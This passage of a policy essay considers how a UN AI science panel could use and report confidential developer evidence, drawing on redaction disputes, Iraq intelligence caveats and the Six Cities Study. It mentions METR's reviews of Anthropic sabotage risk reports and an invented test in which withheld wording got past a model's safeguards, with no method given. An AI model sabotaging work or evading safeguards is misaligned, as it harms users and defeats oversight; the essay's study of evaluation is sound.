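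A panel could make the same mistake with a range. If a model raised novices' success rates by 9.8 points and the panel had defined substantial help as a 10-point rise, reporting "less than 10 points" would be accurate but falsely reassuring. The panel should choose the limits of its ranges before it sees the results, and say when a figure is close to a limit that matters.

### The cryptography statement

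On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses, or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when.

Part of this was already public. On 2 December, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical attack against newer cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The US announcement was too vague for readers to tell whether it concerned the same work.

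Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) clarified this on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms. He declined to identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI added in their own statement that the weaknesses did not affect the American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography.

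A panel can avoid confusion by stating from the start what its finding does not cover. Disclosing these limits usually gives an attacker little help. For a biological finding, the panel might say that the result concerned one unreleased model and did not apply to models already on sale.

The British confirmation made the claim more credible, because a second government put its reputation behind it. But the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and it is unclear from Whitehouse's reported remarks how anyone checked it. British experts may have repeated the mathematics, read the American analysis or done something in between. A panel that asks another body to confirm a finding should state how that body checked it.

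The statement was useful despite the secrecy because it came with advice. Organisations could move to the newer standards without knowing what was wrong with the old ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought their moves forward to the first half of 2027. A panel that found a dangerous model would have no replacement to recommend, but it could still advise governments to delay the model's release or to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders more strictly.

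### What to put in a confidential annex

The panel could write a confidential annex for the few people who need to check a finding. The UN has used a simple version of this. In 2005, its commission of inquiry on Darfur published a report on war crimes but put the names of 51 suspects in a sealed file, which the Secretary-General passed to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who had the power to act on it.

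An annex on AI would be harder to manage because it would contain technical reasoning that the panel might need to update. For each sensitive sentence in the public report, it could give the exact figures, the supporting documents, the reason for keeping them secret and a date for reviewing that decision. A training method might be safe to publish in two years, while a corrected laboratory step would stay restricted.

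Choosing who may read a confidential annex is a political problem as well as a security problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish summarised or redacted reports and give the full ones to company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. A UN panel reports to 193 countries and cannot send all of them instructions for growing a pathogen. But if it sent the annex only to the United States and China, the other countries would reasonably object that two governments knew more about a shared danger than they did.

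The panel could reduce the unfairness by publishing every conclusion that a government might need to act on. The annex would then contain only the supporting evidence. A health ministry without access to the annex would know that a model was dangerous and how sure the panel was, but not which step in the procedure the model had corrected.

A scientist with access to both the confidential annex and the public report should also compare them and check whether someone who read only the public report would reach the same conclusion. If the annex gives a 20-point rise in success rates and the public report mentions "some improvement", the public report is too weak, even though it is not false. METR, for instance, received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

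### A sample finding

The finding below is invented. Its numbers come from the earlier example with 120 volunteers, in which 24 of the 60 people using the new model wrote a workable plan, compared with 12 of the other 60. Here the developer ran the test.

| Part of the finding | What the panel would publish |
|---|---|
| Public claim | An unreleased model probably gives people without scientific training more help in planning work on a dangerous virus than search engines and older models do. The share of workable plans rose by 20 percentage points, and the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36. |
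| Confidence | High that the model helped in this test. Moderate that the rise is at least 10 points, which the panel defined in advance as substantial. Low that the volunteers could have carried out their plans in a laboratory. |
| Type of evidence | One randomised test by the developer, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The panel's readers saw the protocol, all the transcripts and the graders' marks. |
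| What was withheld | The laboratory steps, permanently. The wording that got past the safeguards, until the developer fixes them or for 90 days, whichever is sooner. The name of the model, until its release. |
| Who checked it | Two biologists read the transcripts and a statistician repeated the calculations. None has worked for the developer. The other panel members read a summary. Nobody repeated the test or checked whether the developer had run others. |
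| Dissent | One biologist thought the graders had accepted several plans that would fail, and put the rise nearer 10 points. The other biologist disagreed. |

The confidence line has three levels because a single word would hide the most important difference. The numbers are good evidence that the model helped people write plans, but poor evidence about a real attack. A newspaper might still report only the first finding, so the panel should also state the limitation in its press release.

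Withholding the model's name until its release protects the developer from a premature scandal, but governments need the name before the model goes on sale. The panel could tell the relevant safety institutes immediately and publish the name on the day of release, unless the developer has reduced the danger by then and let the readers confirm it. If the developer cancels the model, the panel may never need to publish the name.

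The dissent is useful because readers can see what the disagreement is about and roughly how much it matters. If the report said only "One member disagreed", they would have to guess whether the dissenter thought the model harmless or far more dangerous. But with only two biologists, the developer can probably work out who dissented. The panel should ask both beforehand whether they accept that, and make sure the developer cannot exclude either from the next review because of the dissent.

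### Who should decide disputed redactions?

For example, nobody had this job when a dispute arose over METR's assessment. On 27 November, Liam Byrne wrote to Anthropic about the deletions. He chairs the House of Commons committee that had criticised Britain's lack of legal access to AI models. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the full report or the missing information. White (2026) repeated Anthropic's argument that the details could help competitors, but accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

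Byrne (2026) replied the same day that reasons for keeping information from the public do not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for the report in confidence by 11 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had already suggested that the US Congress should also want to see it and subpoena Anthropic.

Byrne's argument is right in principle, because METR had read the same material without publishing it. But a company could reasonably treat politicians differently from evaluators. Members of the British Parliament cannot be sued for what they reveal in a debate, so a promise of confidentiality would depend on their self-restraint. Letting one or two of the committee's expert advisers read the material at Anthropic's office might satisfy both sides.

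Neither letter establishes whether each deletion was justified, and each of the parties would make a poor judge. Anthropic has an interest in deleting too much. The committee cannot assess passages it has not seen. METR has seen them, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny.

The evaluator can still provide some assurance by reading the full and redacted versions and signing a statement about the deletions. For a panel, the signers could confirm that every deletion fits a reason the agreement permits, and that the deletions together do not make the model look safer or more dangerous than the full evidence does. If they could not confirm the second point, the panel would have to reword its conclusion or tell the public whether the missing evidence makes the model look safer or more dangerous.

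METR's practice has varied. METR's (2026) review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 included a section on the redactions for the public version. Another report, from February 2026, relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR disclosed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. In the November assessment, METR confirmed that it had described every deletion important to its conclusions. Those descriptions help readers see where the gaps are, but they don't establish whether Anthropic needed to make the deletions.

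Someone outside both organisations should therefore settle disagreements between the panel and the developer. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over conclusions. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A similar body could appoint arbitrators for a panel, although China and the United States might each reject a body based in the other country. The panel and the developer could instead agree on two or three possible arbitrators before the work begins.

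The arbitrator would need different experts for different claims. A biologist can judge whether a laboratory detail that the developer calls hazardous adds anything to what textbooks already contain. Someone who knows the industry can judge whether a figure that the developer calls commercially sensitive would save a competitor time or money. For example, if a developer wanted to delete the number of volunteers in its test as a trade secret, the arbitrator should refuse, because learning that there were 120 would not help a rival build a better model.

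The panel should leave a disputed passage out of the report while the arbitrator considers it, since nobody can take back a published secret. It should publish everything else on schedule and mark the gap as disputed. Otherwise a developer could delay the whole report by objecting to one sentence.

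## Should readers believe conclusions they cannot check?

Even if an arbitrator fairly settles every dispute over deletions, nearly all readers of a panel's report will have to accept its main conclusion without seeing the evidence. A health ministry told that a new model is safe may reasonably ask why it should believe two biologists and a statistician it has never met.

### The case against secret evidence

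The motto of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, is *Nullius in verba*, or "take nobody's word for it". *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* starts from this motto and argues that "the demand for trust alone weakens credibility". With the data and code, other researchers can repeat a calculation, try different methods and look for errors.

Most people never check scientific conclusions themselves, but they benefit because others can. A reader in Lagos who has never looked at a climate model knows that any competent rival could examine it, and could make a career by finding a serious mistake. Rivals cannot examine secret evidence. If the developer has approved everyone who reads it, an error may survive because nobody with a motive to find it had access.

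The developer also ran the tests, knows which ones went badly and chooses what to put in the data room. It could show the panel 12 reassuring tests and leave out a worrying thirteenth. The panel's biologists might reason correctly from the 12 and still reach a false conclusion, which the public would find more persuasive than the developer's own press release because of the panel's reputation.

### Why people rely on experts anyway

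"Epistemic Dependence", a 1985 article by the philosopher John Hardwig, describes a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done all the work alone, so each had to take most of the result on trust. Hardwig concluded that insisting on thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because a person who believed only what they could check would know much less.

Another American philosopher, Alvin Goldman, asked in 2001 how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at whether other experts agree with them. A panel can publish the credentials and financial interests of the people who saw the confidential material, but it can give only part of their arguments, and few other experts will have seen enough to agree or disagree.

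The panel can build a track record even if its evidence stays secret, though this takes longer. If it finds that an unreleased model gives novices little help with biological weapons, outside biologists can check that finding once the model is released. Several findings that later proved correct would be better evidence of the panel's reliability than any rule about data rooms.

Hardwig and Goldman give good reasons to accept a conclusion without seeing its basis. Their reasons apply less well when the developer can choose which files the panel sees. Patients trust a doctor partly because the doctor decides which tests to order, and they would be right to put less trust in a doctor who saw only the results a drug company had picked.

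### How suspicion changes a verdict

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a panel's assessments find 90% of safe models "safe", but also 10% of unsafe ones. A reader starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Out of 100 such models, 45 of the 50 safe ones and 5 of the 50 unsafe ones would get a "safe" verdict. After reading that verdict, the reader should therefore put the chance that the model is safe at:

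45 / (45 + 5) = 90%

Now suppose the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer curated the evidence, so that the panel would conclude "safe" regardless of the truth. The chance of a "safe" verdict becomes:

- for a safe model, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93
- for an unsafe model, 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37

The reader's new estimate is:

0.93 / (0.93 + 0.37) ≈ 72%

The reader's doubt has nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%. But the reader is still 72% confident, well above the 50% where they would have stayed if the panel had refused to look at secret evidence.

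| Reader's estimate of the chance of curation | Confidence that the model is safe after a "safe" verdict |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% |

Two governments that both start at 50% could thus end up far apart after reading the same report. One that put the chance of curation at 5% would move to 86%, while one that put it at 60% would move only to 60%. Because the evidence is secret, they could not argue about the tests, only about whether to trust the developer and the panel.

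The example assumes that developers curate evidence equally often for safe and unsafe models. That is generous, because a developer with a dangerous model has more to hide. If developers instead curated the evidence for 60% of unsafe models and no safe ones, the overall rate of curation would still be 30%, but the reader's confidence would rise only to 58%.

Warnings are much more reliable, because a developer that selects evidence to get a "safe" verdict never causes an "unsafe" one by doing so. A reader who sees an "unsafe" verdict can still be 90% sure that the model is unsafe. Confidential access may therefore be more useful for warning readers than for reassuring them. This reasoning would not apply if a rival company or a hostile government had selected the files.

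### Iraq's weapons and the missing caveats

In 2002 the American government's case about Iraqi weapons rested on evidence that the public could not see. On 1 October US intelligence agencies completed a classified joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate. Three days later, a week before Congress voted to authorise war, the director of central intelligence published a white paper with very similar conclusions.

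The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), compared the two texts and found important differences:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that" Iraq has some agents | Iraq has some agents, which it could potentially use against the American homeland |
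| Chemical weapons | "Little specific information" on the stockpile, which is probably 100 to 500 tons | The stockpile is probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Department of Energy thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Probably for delivering biological agents, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably for delivering biological agents |

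The Senate committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. It also noted that the dissenters who were unnamed or left out were widely regarded as the leading experts on the points in dispute. The Department of Energy had the government's nuclear specialists, and Air Force intelligence was mainly responsible for analysing drones.

The word "most" was misleading too. Four of the agencies analysed intelligence from every kind of source, and they split two against two over whether the tubes were for nuclear weapons. The classified estimate could refer to "most agencies" only because it also counted two that mainly collected intelligence. A panel could mislead readers in the same way if it reported that "most members" agreed with a finding about pathogens when its only two biologists disagreed with each other.

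The officials involved gave ordinary reasons for the changes. One had told the drafters to avoid "we" because nobody yet knew which part of the government would be named as the author. Others said they kept disagreements between agencies out of public documents in case a foreign government learned which cover story would be believable. The changes made the document's claims sound much more certain, even if nobody had intended to deceive.

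The estimate would still have been wrong with the caveats restored. The WMD Commission, appointed by the president, judged in its *Case Study* that the main assessments of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons were "all wrong". Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons factories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts had not made clear how thin the evidence was, even in the classified estimate. The commission also found that frequent reports to the president could seem to confirm one another when they came from the same source.

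Excessive suspicion caused errors as well. When Iraq claimed that the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated the claim as a cover story. According to the WMD Commission, the analysts had built a theory that almost no evidence could disprove. A reader who treats every reassuring finding about an AI model as proof of a cover-up would make the same mistake.

Britain's dossier of September 2002 raised a similar problem. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reported that Lord Butler's inquiry criticised officials for not making the limits of the intelligence clear. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a chapter of Britain's later Iraq Inquiry, quotes Butler's explanation that experienced readers would have noticed the warnings in the original assessments, but the public had no way to know about them. Readers of the dossier may also have assumed that the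 government had stronger intelligence than it had published. A panel's readers could easily assume the same about its confidential evidence.

### When sound studies depend on private data

A panel that ignores everything it cannot publish would avoid these problems, but its assessment can be less accurate. In 1993 researchers at Harvard published the Six Cities Study, which followed 8,111 Americans and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. They had promised to keep the participants' medical information confidential. The study became a basis for American limits on fine particles in the air, which were costly for power companies. Critics called the study "secret science", according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*.

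The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), industry and campaign groups had called for an independent check. A separate team got access to the confidential records and compared a sample of about 250 questionnaires and death certificates with the data the Harvard researchers had used. It found a programming error that had dropped about 1% of the follow-up time. After correcting the error, the team reproduced almost all the original results, including the 26% difference.

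On 6 January 2021 the EPA nevertheless issued a rule that would have given "lesser consideration" to important studies if the public could not get the underlying data on how exposure affects health. E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump's 'secret science' rule* reported that conservatives and industry groups had called for the rule, while critics feared it would weaken regulation. Officials would have had to give even a sound study less weight because its researchers had protected participants' privacy.

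The final rule allowed more exceptions than its critics sometimes suggested. Harvard EELP's *The Downfall of the "Secret Science" Rule*, a legal analysis critical of the rule, mentions in a note that private data could qualify if the EPA had restricted access "in a manner sufficient for independent validation". The agency's head could also exempt individual studies, but officials would have had to justify each exemption, and opponents could then have challenged it in court.

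A federal judge in Montana ruled on 27 January that the EPA had wrongly treated the rule as an internal procedure that could take effect immediately. The court struck down the rule on 1 February at the request of the new administration. The judge did not decide how much weight scientists should give to private data.

The dispute has since returned in a milder form. According to the Justice Department, President Trump ordered federal agencies in May 2025 to publish the data behind influential science, with exceptions for national security, personal information and confidential business information. The EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) promises to make data public "when feasible" and says the agency keeps some private data in a secure enclave.

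The Six Cities Study is a strong argument against excluding evidence merely because it is private, but a weaker one for trusting AI developers. The Harvard researchers withheld data to protect the people they had studied, and had no product whose sales depended on the result. A developer is protecting its own secrets, and a bad result could cost it billions of dollars. The private air pollution data became convincing after outsiders checked it, and a panel would need to arrange a similar check.

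### Does openness make people more trusting?

Many people say they value openness in science. *Signaling the trustworthiness of science* reports a 2019 survey of 1,253 American adults, in which 68% said that whether scientists share their data and methods matters in deciding to believe a finding. Disclosure of funding mattered to 63%, and publication in a peer-reviewed journal to 55%. Only 7% of the people contacted took part, and what people tell a pollster may differ from how they react to a real report.

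The measured effects are smaller. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* combined 436 results from 49 studies of transparency and trust in government and found an average positive effect of 0.13, which is small by any standard such reviews commonly use. Even that average may be too high. Ripamonti, who reviewed this literature for a thesis, found that many observational studies measure transparency and trust from the same source, which can inflate the connection between them. Experiments give more mixed results.

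*Transparency and trust* describes three experiments, which found that openness did not raise trust in a government organisation and could lower it if people were disappointed by how open the organisation was. But in the online experiment in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, low transparency made participants who knew little about the subject think the government less competent, whether or not they were generally inclined to trust it.

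Signs of good scientific method also have uneven effects. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which they gave people fictitious criminal cases with short summaries of research on memory. Participants rated their confidence in the research and the suspect's guilt on 100-point scales. Each experiment had one group with doctorates and one without, and the analysis included 89 to 91 participants per group.

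Both groups had more confidence in studies with about 1,000 participants than in studies with about 10. Neither had more confidence when the researchers had registered their plans in advance. People with doctorates also rated replications and reviews of many studies as more reliable than single studies, but the other group did not. None of these features changed how guilty either group thought the suspect was.

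None of these experiments tested a panel that relied on secret evidence, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that a second team or a published dissent might impress other scientists but change few minds among the public. The stronger reason to adopt such safeguards is that they can make a panel's conclusions more accurate.

### Remedies for readers outside the data room

A second team with equal access is the most obvious safeguard, and it worked well for the Six Cities Study. But it does little about curation if both teams get the same files. In the earlier example, suppose a second team also concludes "safe", and that any honest mistakes by the two teams are independent. The reader's confidence becomes:

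(0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3) ≈ 74%

The second team raises the reader's confidence by only two percentage points, because a curated file would mislead both teams. Reducing the suspected chance of curation from 30% to 10% would help far more, raising confidence to 83% with a single team. The second team should therefore be able to choose its own documents and interview staff the first team did not meet.

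A panel should also ask for evidence against the conclusion. The Senate committee's staff started with about 15,000 pages of intelligence on Iraq, identified judgments that these pages did not support, and asked for more evidence. They then requested any intelligence that contradicted the agencies' analysis, such as signs that Iraq had abandoned its biological weapons programme. A panel could similarly ask a developer for every test in which the model helped novices more than the average. The developer could still hide such a test, but only by answering a direct question falsely.

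The second team's remit also matters. The White House refused to show the Senate committee the president's daily intelligence briefings. The presidential commission later saw the relevant ones but had no authority to examine how politicians had used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that readers therefore could not judge whether too much pressure from the White House had caused the failure. Readers of a second AI team's report might have the same problem if the team could read every transcript but not ask who had chosen the tests.

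If the dissent had been published in 2002, readers would have learned that the nuclear specialists doubted the nuclear explanation for the tubes. For a panel, the dissenter's field is usually more informative than the number of dissenters. If explaining the objection would reveal a dangerous laboratory step, the panel could publish only the dissenter's field and whether they thought the model more or less dangerous than the majority did.

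A list of refused requests helps readers better estimate the chance of curation. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence set a good example. It named the briefings it had not received and explained that, without them, it could not fully determine whether the agencies had passed their judgments to policymakers properly. It had also asked for other white papers to find out whether avoiding "we" was normal practice, but it got no answer and so left the question open. However, such a list cannot include a test that nobody outside the company knew about.

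A panel can also separate what public evidence supports from what the secret file adds. For example, it might report that published studies alone would make it 60% confident that a model was safe, and that the file raised this to 85%. A reader who distrusted the developer could discount the increase and still rely on the 60% figure. This remedy is the most useful one to a sceptical government, though there may be little public evidence about a model that nobody outside the company has used.

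After the Butler report of 2004, British intelligence began putting a box on the front page of each assessment describing the strengths and weaknesses of the underlying intelligence, according to an official quoted in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*. A panel could put a similar box on the first page of its report.

Later declassification lets historians and rival scientists check the work, and the prospect of it may make a panel more careful. But declassification usually comes too late for the original decision. The White House released the estimate's main judgments, including some of the dissents, in July 2003, four months after the invasion of Iraq. The organisation under criticism may also control the release. The National Security Archive (2004) pointed out that when the Senate report came out a year later, the CIA was still reviewing blacked-out passages about the caveats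 missing from the white paper.

A panel should therefore agree on release dates before it reads the file and leave a copy with a custodian that the developer does not control. The protocol and the graders' marks, for example, could come out after two years. The panel should not expect this promise to win much trust in the meantime. *Latent transparency and trust in government* reports two American survey experiments in which reminding people of their legal right to request government records did not increase their trust in government agencies, and may have slightly reduced it.

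### Countries without a reader in the room

The UN panel has 40 members, so at least 153 of the UN's 193 member states have no citizen on it. If only three people read a developer's file, at least 190 member states have no citizen among the readers. The readers may represent those countries' interests well, but the countries' governments have no direct way to know whether they do.

Oweke distinguishes a panel's scientific credibility, which requires independence from governments, from its political legitimacy, which requires governments to see it as responsive and representative. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on administration and governance, and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Confidential access would make this disagreement harder to settle,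 because a small group acceptable to a developer is unlikely to represent the world.

An excluded country might also accept every fact in the report and still object to the choice of questions. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as a risk is partly a political choice. Kenya, for instance, might care more about whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili than about how it answers in English. If nobody asked the developer about Swahili, the panel's conclusion could be correct but of little use to Kenya.

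Governments could therefore submit questions before the readers enter the data room. The readers would have to answer each one publicly, or explain why they could not. This would give every country some influence over what the panel examined without giving more people access to hazardous information.

The panel could also choose readers by lot from a pool of qualified scientists nominated by every region, and change them for each assessment. At least one reader should come from a country with reason to doubt the developer. Governments suspicious of American companies would find a "safe" verdict on an American model more convincing if a Chinese biologist had signed it. An American reader would likewise make a verdict on a Chinese model more convincing to governments suspicious of Chinese companies. If export controls or the developer's objections prevent this, the panel should say so.

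Morse and colleagues proposed that a council of governments could add dissenting footnotes to the UN panel's annual report. The UN did not adopt the council, but the idea could be adapted to secret evidence. A government that had not seen the file could record that the panel had not answered its question, or that the developer had rejected a qualified reader the government had nominated, but it could not credibly claim that the biologists had misread the file. Some governments would misuse the footnotes to protect their own companies, so the panel should be free to reply beside them.

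Once a model is on sale, countries that had nobody with confidential access can do some checking themselves. If the panel published some harmless questions and the unreleased model's scores on them, a university in Nairobi could test the commercial version on the same questions. A large difference in scores would give Kenya a specific reason to ask what had changed.
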